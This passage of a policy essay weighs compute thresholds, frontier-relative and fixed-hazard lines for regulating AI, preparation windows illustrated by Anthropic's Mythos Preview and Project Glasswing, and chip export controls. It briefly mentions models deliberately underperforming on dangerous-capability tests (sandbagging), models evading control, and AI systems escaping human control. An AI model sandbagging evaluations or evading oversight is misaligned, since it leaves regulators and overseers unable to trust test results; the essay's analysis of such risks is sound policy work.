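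Hooker then led the research lab at Cohere, the company that made Aya, but other companies' models show the same pattern. A stronger objection is that these studies compare newer small models with older large ones. That is good evidence that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence that compute can't separate strong models from weak ones in any given year.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists extra inference, distillation and fine-tuning as ways around a training-compute threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that a compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it instead of dealing with the risk.

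*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the use of compute for thresholds but concedes that it is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute predicts how well a model predicts text, which predicts its capabilities, which predict its risks, and each link is imperfect. If each of these three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

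Heim and Koessler still consider training compute the best initial filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Cheating is also hard, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods usually gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler would use the filter only to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and would let the test results determine most of the safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

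Both sides therefore agree that compute can't show whether a model is dangerous, but disagree about whether it is good enough for deciding which models to examine. Events since 2024 have weakened Heim and Koessler's case for a filter near the frontier. They described 10^25 to 10^26 as the frontier of the time, and thought that covering models between 10^24 and 10^25 would be "a very cautious approach". DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 fall in that range. They also advised regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, but developers now use far more reinforcement learning.

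A compute threshold can also matter more in practice than its legal status suggests. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that officials with scarce resources need a way to choose which models to evaluate, and that the threshold provides one. Officials can manage without it while everyone knows which few companies matter, but not if many more companies can build frontier models.

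### The case for following the frontier

A threshold that moves with the frontier focuses regulators on the models most likely to pose unfamiliar dangers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new risks should appear in them first. GPT-5 is a partial exception, since OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than GPT-4.5. The argument still holds if regulators measure closeness to the frontier by capability as well as compute.

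The companies that train these models can also afford a thorough search for unknown dangers, which takes specialists, weeks of testing and access to unpublished details of the model. With around 15 models a year, a regulator could examine each one properly. It could also stop overseeing a model once better ones had replaced it and years of use had revealed most of what it could do.

EU legislators seem to have intended the threshold to follow the frontier. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler read this as a group of models that changes over time, because the legislators would otherwise have named a date. If so, the Commission should raise the 10^25 presumption as the frontier advances. The presumption would then no longer automatically cover models below the new threshold,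 even if they were as dangerous as before. For now, 10^25 covers more models than a purely relative rule would.

Hooker proposes a relative threshold, under which regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, not just compute, and examine the top 5–10%. The EU similarly defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median, so the threshold moves with incomes. Hooker would also rank different types of model separately, for example biological models apart from general-purpose ones.

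A percentile threshold also has a problem, because it depends on which models regulators count. If developers released 200 models in a year, the top 5% would be 10 models. If hobbyists also published 2,000 slightly modified copies of small models, the top 5% would be 110 models, even though the frontier had not changed. Counting only new base models would mostly solve this.

Any threshold set relative to the frontier can also exempt developers because a competitor trained a larger model. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run. If one company trains a model with 10^28 operations while its rivals stay at 5×10^26, the threshold rises to 10^27, and the rivals' future models of 5×10^26 operations fall below it. Regulators could prevent this by always covering at least the ten most capable developers.

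### The case for a fixed level of danger

A fixed-hazard threshold still covers a dangerous model after the frontier has moved on, because the harm a model can help someone cause doesn't depend on whether better models exist. It would also catch cases that no practical compute threshold could. O'Brien and colleagues put filtered biological knowledge back into a small model in about 17 hours on two chips. Doing the same to a much more capable open-weight model would take trivial compute, but the result might be dangerous.

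Without such a line, small developers largely judge the safety of their own models. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) notes that below the EU threshold, only the developer has to consider a model safe to release, unless the Act's scientific panel intervenes, and that there is no generally accepted standard for that decision. Small models trained on scattered computers would also be easier to hide from a regulator that monitors compute.

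American officials and legislators have tried to write thresholds of this sort, which the Institute for Law & AI compares in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, described models that could substantially help non-experts make weapons, even if the models had safeguards meant to prevent it. But for reporting duties, the order used a placeholder of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

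The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. This would have stopped developers from escaping the bill through better algorithms. But the comparison would have been hard to make, since by July 2024 nobody had officially reported training a model with that much compute.

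Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and legislators replaced the performance clause with a condition that the model cost more than $100 million to train. The original clause could have come to cover cheaper models, but the cost condition would have exempted larger training runs as computing got cheaper. If $100 million bought 10^26 operations at the start, and chips improved by 49% a year, it would buy 3.3×10^26 after three years. The final version would have protected small developers well, but it would have missed cheap models that were as dangerous as expensive ones.

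A fixed-hazard line is politically difficult because it covers smaller developers as training costs fall. In the worked example, training a model with the capability costs about $18 million after three years, which many medium-sized companies and some university consortia could afford. Later, a small firm might acquire the capability by fine-tuning someone else's model. Many of these developers have no safety staff, and they might stop publishing useful work if they had to meet the full set of frontier duties.

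The line also depends on accurate tests, and Heim and Koessler explain why these are hard to achieve. Small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's score, and failing to find a capability doesn't prove its absence. Developers might choose favourable tests or train a model to do badly on them. A model might also deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. Biology has no public tests as good as those for hacking, so a fixed-hazard line would be harder to operate there, although the potential harm may be greater.

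Compute is a poor substitute for testing how dangerous specialised biological tools are. Heim and Koessler report that such tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data. A compute threshold low enough to cover the dangerous ones would probably cover many harmless ones too.

The danger posed by a given capability changes over time. Software companies may fix the vulnerabilities that a hacking skill exploits, or governments may stockpile treatments for a disease. Heim and Koessler therefore doubt that regulators should always tie thresholds to the same level of capability. A regulator needs a way to retire a threshold set at a fixed level of danger once society can cope with that danger, and should have to justify doing so with evidence.

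### When public models offer the same help

The FRONTIER Act could stop covering a danger without anyone deciding that it should. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' July text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do this is by providing help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, but the help counts only if it "is not publicly available", so it would stop counting once it became public.

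Suppose company A builds the first model that can help a novice make a certain weapon. Nobody else offers that help, so the risk counts as catastrophic. Six months later, another developer publishes an open-weight model that gives the same help. Company B then trains a frontier model with the same ability. B can argue that its model offers only publicly available assistance and so creates no catastrophic risk of this kind. A could use the same argument to justify removing its safeguards. The emergency powers also depend on catastrophic risk, so the government might be unable to use them against either model on this ground.

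If open-weight models stayed as close behind the frontier in hacking as AISI found them in July, a new form of hacking help might count as a catastrophic risk for only about half a year. The definition would still cover models that evade control or carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, because those parts don't depend on what is public.

A separate clause provides an answer to A and B. It excludes risks from information that people can get in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This suggests that the sponsors did not want one AI model's output to excuse another's. If the definition already excluded help from any public model, that wording would achieve very little, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

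But a company's lawyers could use the same clause to argue the opposite. The sponsors evidently knew how to exclude AI models from the comparison, but didn't do so in the part about weapons. That part also concerns "assistance", while the exclusion concerns "information". A novice may find every fact they need in a textbook and still need help working out why an experiment failed. It is uncertain which reading a court would prefer.

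Read literally, the bill could also let a developer escape the definition by releasing its model, because a model that anyone can use makes its own assistance publicly available. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's summary avoids this problem by using the phrase "not otherwise publicly available", which compares the model with other sources. That part of the bill omits the word "otherwise".

Safeguards on one company's model prevent less harm once anyone can download an equally helpful one, though they may still stop casual misuse. But if a rule excuses each new model because a similar one is already available, nobody is responsible for the total risk, and the least careful publisher in effect sets the standard for everyone.

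California's SB 53 avoids the problem. The text published by Counsel Stack refers to "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That standard depends on what human experts can do, so it doesn't weaken when another model catches up. Congress could get a similar result by counting any weapons assistance that the public can't get from sources other than foundation models, and by letting officials publicly declare that a danger no longer counts.

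### Who moves the line, and how fast?

Legislatures are slow to amend definitions. The Institute for Law & AI notes that agencies can usually update a rule faster and know more about the technology, but that courts can strike down a regulation on grounds that wouldn't affect a statute. American courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law, and they expect Congress to authorise major decisions clearly. The Institute suggests that legislators could put a general definition in the statute and have an agency maintain the technical details.

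The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern, but its instructions for setting thresholds fit poorly with its ban on lowering them. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers models presenting catastrophic risk and must account for better algorithms, which are the main reason to lower a threshold. Any change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. In the worked example, the compute needed for the dangerous capability falls by more than 40% in that time, and by almost 90% in the two years allowed between reviews.

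The EU AI Act tells the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates its threshold, which Heim and Koessler think may be a mistake. Cheaper chips don't change how dangerous a model trained with 10^25 operations is. They let more developers reach the threshold, so raising it for that reason would save regulators and small firms money but would mean accepting more risk. Heim and Koessler recommend that officials consider whether to update a threshold at least every couple of months, and that they also take account of new knowledge about risks and how well society has adapted.

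A formula would be faster than any of these procedures. A law could set the line at a tenth of the record without further decisions, but someone would have to know the record. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is so uncertain that a tenth of the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7×10^24 to 1.5×10^27, a range too wide to set a legal line. So developers would have to report their largest runs confidentially. The regulator could then publish the line once a year so that companies knew before training whether it would apply to them.

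Another formula would lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, which amounts to regulating effective compute instead of raw operations. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute because researchers don't agree on how to calculate it and outsiders lack the necessary information. An error in the assumed rate of improvement would also compound each year. If the law divided the threshold by three each year but algorithms became ten times more efficient, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years.

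### Combining the lines

Heim and Koessler's two-stage approach, in which compute selects the models and tests determine the safeguards, leaves room for both kinds of threshold. One workable version would have these parts:

| Part | Models covered | Main duty | Purpose | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification line | Training runs above about 10^25 operations | Notify the regulator and take a short standard test | Find models that need a closer look | The regulator can raise or lower it |
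| Frontier-relative line | Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, or about as capable as the leaders | A broad search for new dangers, with outside review | Discover dangers nobody has identified | The regulator recalculates it every year |
| Fixed-hazard line | Any model that passes the test for a named danger | Safeguards against that danger | Keep known dangers covered | It stays until the regulator retires it |

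If a follower trains a model with 2×10^25 operations three years into the worked example, it avoids the expensive search for unknown dangers because the relative line is 320 times higher. It still has to notify the regulator and take the short test, which detects the dangerous capability. The company then needs safeguards against only that danger.

After 3.1 years, models with the capability would start to fall below the notification line too. Officials could lower the line, but they would eventually be asking for reports from hundreds of harmless projects. A strong score on general tests would then be a better reason to examine a model. Officials could require the short test once a closed model reached a certain score, however much compute it had used, and could run the test themselves on models with published weights.

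Small developers would need help, so the government could provide the standard test free of charge and run it for universities and start-ups. A company that modifies an existing model should have to test the modified model only if the changes add or restore a named danger. An ordinary firm adapting a model to its own documents would therefore not need to test it. No threshold can stop someone from secretly stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model, because that person would ignore the rule.

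Biology would remain the hardest case until better tests exist. In the meantime, regulators could borrow the EU's use of a presumption. If a general-purpose model did as well on broad scientific tests as models already known to be dangerous, the regulator would presume that it could give similarly dangerous help, unless the developer showed otherwise. This would catch some harmless models, but the developer is usually in the best position to supply the evidence, because it knows the most about what its model learned and whether the training data was filtered.

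## How long is the preparation window, and is it long enough?

A law cannot stop a dangerous capability from spreading, even if it still covers that capability afterward. Rules on frontier developers may still be worth having if they give everyone else warning of a new danger and time to prepare.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this preparation window an "adaptation buffer". She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts such measures as a way to slow the spread, but thinks they would become intrusive and ineffective if governments relied on them for more than a couple of years. She imagines a similar problem with nuclear weapons, in which a bomb needs less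 uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability, as they already do by keeping new models closed. They can also forecast the capability earlier, for example by running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon.

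Pilz and colleagues call the same interval a "critical period". They want governments to make leading developers share what they know about new dangers, and to hire those developers to build defences with their best models. This works only if a better model helps the defender. It probably does in hacking, where a strong model can find a flaw before a weaker one exploits it. In biology, even a very good protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a worse one.

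Many useful defences don't involve AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) groups defences by when they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, defence stops the attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. For an attack on a power company, these might be a treaty that lets police pursue hackers abroad, software that detects intruders, and a plan for restoring electricity quickly. The company could write its plan in weeks, but governments might take years to negotiate the treaty, so a warning that leaves enough time for the plan may come too late for the treaty.

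### Calculating the window

The preparation window opens when a leading developer reaches a dangerous capability and closes when people can get that capability without the leader's safeguards. Defenders can use only the part that remains after they find out. Let H be the time the leader holds the model back before general release, L the public lag between that release and an equivalent open-weight model, and D the time before defenders are told and given access. The usable window is

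W = L + H − D.

If the preparation window lasts for time W and a defence takes time T to put in place, society is exposed for T − W, or not at all if W is longer than T.

D can be negative. If a developer correctly forecasts a capability six months before any model has it, defenders gain six months to prepare, though they cannot yet use a model with that capability.

Holding a model back for longer does not always lengthen the window. Suppose a follower is working independently and will publish an equivalent model on September 1 whatever the leader does. If the leader delays its release by a month, H grows by a month and L shrinks by the same amount, so the window stays the same length. The delay adds time only if the follower needs the leader's public model, for instance to train on its outputs. It also prevents attackers from misusing the leader's own model in the meantime. Telling defenders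 a month earlier always gives them another month to prepare.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best test so far of a deliberate head start began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier frontier models, mainly in multi-stage attacks. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

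On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that passed most hacking and biology requests to a weaker model. It also gave vetted partners Mythos 5, which lacked some of those restrictions. Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28.

If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assumed, and Z.ai kept to its date, the window looks like this:

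| Term | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| H, held back from the public | February 15 to June 9 | 114 |
| L, public lag | June 9 to August 28 | 80 |
| D, first partners | February 15 to April 7 | 51 |
| D, partners added in June | February 15 to June 2 | 107 |

The first partners had 143 days to prepare (80 + 114 − 51), and the June group had 87. The February date is a guess, but neither result depends on it. Some of the first partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so they had a little longer.

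The calculation treats GLM-5.3 as equal to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and the two were nearly level at building complete browser attacks. But Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a broader set of hacking tests. Since it was announced in August, that places its hacking ability at the level of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The open model had therefore caught up on one of the most dangerous skills, but perhaps not on hacking as a whole.

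Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months of June. The first open-weight one arrived in August, after less than three months, which few people would have predicted. At the end of July, Kimi K3 had completed no attacks in the UK AISI and CAISI browser tests. An official who planned around that result would not have known that the preparation window had only about a month left.

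### Finding flaws and fixing them

The partners found flaws quickly. By May 22, they had found more than 10,000 that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to that day's update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

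Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of those the model had rated serious, and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. A person has to reproduce each flaw, write it up and send it to whoever maintains the software, often a volunteer. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough.

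Anthropic's public dashboard from the same day listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and 97 fixed, as quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, went through Anthropic's separate ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The project was then almost five months old, and GLM-5.3's weights were due at about that time. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) gives a later count by VulnCheck.

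| Date and record | Reported, not marked fixed | Marked fixed |
|---|---|---|
| May 22, dashboard | 1,499 | 97 |
| Almost five months in, ledger | 2,096 | 202 |
| Mid-November, ledger | 4,866 | 217 |

These records are poor. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, and it showed 202 fixes when the dashboard showed 421. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. But even 421 is small compared with the 26,153 findings Anthropic had by then. At the pace of the first five months, maintainers would need about four years to clear the 2,096 outstanding reports, or just under two years if the dashboard is right.

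Many of those reports may not matter much. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check. Anthropic had a reason to withhold them, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but outsiders must therefore take the company's word for most of the total.

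Companies that own their code can fix vulnerabilities much faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, businesses used the tool with the publicly available Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

A fix also protects nobody until users install it. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it or, if a fix appears within that time, about 45 days after the fix. A flaw found on April 7 and fixed on the 90th day would reach the end of this process after 135 days, just inside the first partners' window. Serious Mythos findings took two weeks to fix on average. At that speed, with 45 days for users to update, any flaw reported by June 30 would have completed the process by August 28. The window was long enough for flaws that were dealt with promptly, but much too short to clear the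 backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed.

The queue has since become more dangerous because GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into a working attack before users receive the update, as Epoch AI found with six Firefox releases. Software companies therefore need to deliver fixes faster as well as write them faster.

### Biology

The window in biology is harder to calculate because nobody has published a good estimate of the lag. If the lag is similar to the three to eight months measured for general ability, the window is short compared with the time most of the defences would take.

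| Defence | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one serious software flaw | 2 weeks | Average for Mythos findings |
| Fix it and let users update | 2 to 4.5 months | Disclosure convention |
| Start DNA-synthesis screening rules | 18 months | US plan, 2023 to 2025 |
| Develop and authorise a vaccine | 11 months | Covid-19, 2020 |
| Vaccinate half the world | About 2 years | Covid-19, 2020 to 2021 |

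The vaccine figures are optimistic. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, but the developers were building on years of research into related viruses. Most vaccines have taken far longer, and no one can make a vaccine against an engineered virus that does not yet exist. Governments can use the window to build more general defences, such as factories that can switch products quickly, treatments that work against many viruses and better disease monitoring, but all three take years. Toner, who gives these examples, says she is not a biosecurity expert and does not mean them as actual recommendations.

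In DNA-synthesis screening, companies that sell made-to-order DNA check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen. President Biden's order of October 2023 called for rules on this screening. Officials published a framework in April 2024 and planned to apply it to federally funded buyers from spring 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order, and in May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace the framework. The technical work was fairly quick, but a change of government can restart the process.

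Stockpiling can at least give partial protection early. Suppose a country wants reusable respirators for 20 million essential workers and its suppliers can deliver a million a month. The full stockpile would take 20 months, but a five-month window would be long enough to equip five million workers, who could include most hospital staff.

Estimates of the threat are extremely uncertain. In early 2025 OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner considered this forecast clear enough to conclude that the buffer for that capability had already begun. But passing a written test is different from working in a laboratory, and the danger also depends on how many people would try and how often they would fail even with a model's help. If analysts know the number of attempts, the chance of success and the model's effect on that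 chance each only to within a factor of ten, their estimate of the number of successful attacks could be off by a factor of 1,000 in either direction.

This uncertainty favours defences that would be worth having even without AI, such as respirators, disease monitoring and flexible vaccine factories, which also help against natural pandemics. It also makes waiting for a confirmed capability a poor plan. If Toner was right about early 2025, governments have already had well over a year and a half of warning, much longer than the software industry had for Mythos.

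### Is a head start for a few worth the cost?

Anthropic's programme reached about 200 organisations, while the company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. By that estimate, the programme left out at least 99.8% of them. Because Anthropic chose the members, a private company also had a say in whose systems became safer first.

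The number understates the benefit, because one member's fix can protect all of its users. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the June partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Everyone else still had the public warning and could take many sensible precautions without Mythos. A hospital, for example, can turn on multi-factor authentication, keep better logs and install updates sooner without any AI. But a small organisation with its own unusual software got little from the programme. Anthropic did not open its expanded system of three access tiers to qualifying security professionals until October 6, over a month after GLM-5.3's weights were due.

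*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Tom Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. That was premature for the most advanced attacks, because no open-weight model was then known to match Mythos at them. But Uren was right that preparation could not wait. The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action on AI-driven threats.

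People may ignore such a warning, particularly when it comes from a company that sells the remedy. Independent confirmation helps, which is one reason the British government's tests of Mythos Preview mattered. AISI also describes the lag as preparation time and, in July, pointed organisations to official advice to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defences. It is not known how many did so. Open-source maintainers certainly heard the warning, but they were short of time and staff.

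Delay hurts everyone who would have used the model well. Bernardi and colleagues note that blocking virology questions may hinder a would-be terrorist, but also a student or a scientist working on a cure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that at least 95% of early Fable sessions needed no switch to a weaker model, though Anthropic expected its filters to block some harmless requests at first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium provided a physical bottleneck.

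That is a strong argument against trying to contain a capability indefinitely, but it applies much less to the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Bernardi and colleagues add that better defences eventually make it safer to release models openly, so a short delay could bring some benefits forward if governments and companies use it well. If they don't use it, the delay only deprives users of the model.

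Commercial and political pressure also affect how long a company waits. On June 2 Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It released Fable on June 9. Anthropic attributed the decision to greater confidence in its safeguards, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) cites thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. But Nolan notes that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release.

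Governments can push in the opposite direction by restricting access to models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But the June order on Anthropic also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a set of American organisations got it back on June 26, and criticises the government for having no set process for approving frontier models.

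Faster progress could overwhelm even well-run preparations. If a new dangerous capability appears every four months and each takes 18 months to defend against, governments will be running four or five defence programmes at once. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would close a preparation window without any new model being released. Toner acknowledges both problems, and does not think adaptation would work nearly as well against AI systems that escape human control.

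### Duties that fit a window of months

There were 194 days between mid-February and August 28. The table shows how many of those days would have been left if each step had happened as late as its schedule allows. The schedules for summaries, reviews, threshold changes and audits come from the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Step | Day it could arrive | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to government within a week of a worrying test | 7 | 187 |
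| Summary of risks from internal use, every three months | About 91 | 103 |
| Public report at general release | 114 | 80 |
| Outside review of precautions, every six months | About 182 | 12 |
| Change to a legal threshold, after 180 days' notice | 180 | 14 |
| Yearly audit | 365 | None |

Early notice makes the most difference, and it requires testing during development, because a developer cannot report a capability it has not looked for. The developer should report what the model can do, how reliably, and which defences it thinks would help. Officials could then have the result checked and warn the people responsible for exposed systems, without publishing anything an attacker could use.

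Incident reports, by contrast, alert defenders that someone is already using a capability, possibly sooner than the measured lag would suggest. A 72-hour deadline suits this purpose much better than California's usual 15 days, which is more than a tenth of the time the first Glasswing partners had.

SB 53 does not require developers to give defenders early access. A law could require early access for models that meet a test for a named danger, with published criteria for who qualifies and priority for widely used software and essential services. The Mythos case suggests that access should come with money for repairs. Anthropic initially offered 25 times as much in model credits as in donations to open-source groups, but fixing flaws turned out to be the bottleneck. It has since formed a partnership to help maintainers handle reports.

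Other duties depend on a capability staying with a few firms for longer. Examples are a rule that closed models must refuse to help with a weapon, and a licence that takes a year to obtain, which might delay the leader until a follower has published an equivalent model. Yearly audits are still useful for checking whether a company keeps its promises, since that does not depend on any one capability, but they come too late to prepare anyone for a particular model. For biology, even notice within a week would leave too little time for most defences, so governments need to fund them before a developer reports anything.

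## Which other points of control could take over?

Once a dangerous capability has spread, a government that wants to limit it has to regulate someone other than the first developer. It could regulate companies based on their size, or it could regulate chip suppliers, cloud providers, platforms that distribute models, their users, or sellers of physical materials. These options differ in how many actors officials must supervise, whether officials can enforce rules against them, how long the controls stay effective, and how much they burden legitimate users.

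### Rules for whole companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would change current frontier laws the least. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

Their case against triggers based on training compute rests partly on small but capable models such as o1-mini, and partly on the difficulty of defining the total. Legislators would have to decide whether failed runs count, for example, and a model that kept learning after release would never have a final total. With a trigger based on dangerous abilities, a developer could stay unregulated by not looking for them.

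Rules about individual models can also miss dangers that arise elsewhere in a company. A spy might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage a security system. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two might be dangerous together.

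They compare AI developers to banks. A drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so American law regulates many financial institutions as whole companies. An AI law could similarly require companies to report regularly on any major new capability they find, without anyone having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

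This design is easy to administer. Officials would supervise perhaps five to ten American firms, all of which could afford to comply, and ordinary users would notice little. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one.

Its weakness is that it can miss developers who spend less. Patel and colleagues' estimate of the cost of buying and operating DeepSeek's servers comes to about $640 million a year over four years, so a $1 billion trigger might have missed DeepSeek even if it had been an American company. Teams that built on its published weights needed far less money. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" to serious risks from models behind the frontier. They suggest a second set of company rules if only a few such developers have the dangerous capability, but doubt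 that the number would stay small for long. Strict rules on possessing and using powerful models might then be the only substitute, and they warn that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work.

Company-based rules are therefore better than a compute threshold for monitoring the frontier, but they do little about a capability once it has spread beyond frontier developers.

### Chips and cloud computing

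*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, set out the standard case for governing AI through chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that governments can detect, count and withhold. Very few companies can make the best ones. A government that controls the supply can affect developers it has no power to regulate directly.

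The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that these controls depend on three abilities they do not themselves provide: checking who uses a chip after its sale, detecting shipments through third countries, and stopping restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power.

Smugglers have exploited this. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips through mobile networks, cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, 16 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business on charges of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators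 in such cases reconstructed the route months or years later from shipping and payment records. Procurement records also show that blacklisted Chinese universities obtained Nvidia chips (Yang, 2026).

Chips that report their own location would make smuggling harder to hide. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia had built this technology by December 2025. In March 2026, a House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips.

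Renting computing power has been a simpler way around the controls. On November 19, 2026, the US Commerce Department tried to restrict it with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later needs a licence too. Exporters and data centres must therefore investigate who owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling, but exempts American-owned companies there if exporters file certain reports.

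Some of the burden will fall on honest businesses in those countries. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that the rule could make Thai data centres more expensive and give American cloud companies an advantage. Other customers lose some privacy because a provider cannot check who owns a company without asking.

American policy is also less restrictive than the November rule suggests. In January, the department published conditions in the Federal Register (2026) for licensing some chip sales to China. They cap shipments of each chip to China and Macau at 50% of the volume shipped to American customers, and require buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users. Because the cap rises with American demand, it sets no fixed limit on the total computing power China receives.

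The November rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that abandoning that rule left the underlying legal power intact, and the government used that power in June against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The power is of little use once a developer has published a model's weights.

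### How better methods wear down a limit on chips

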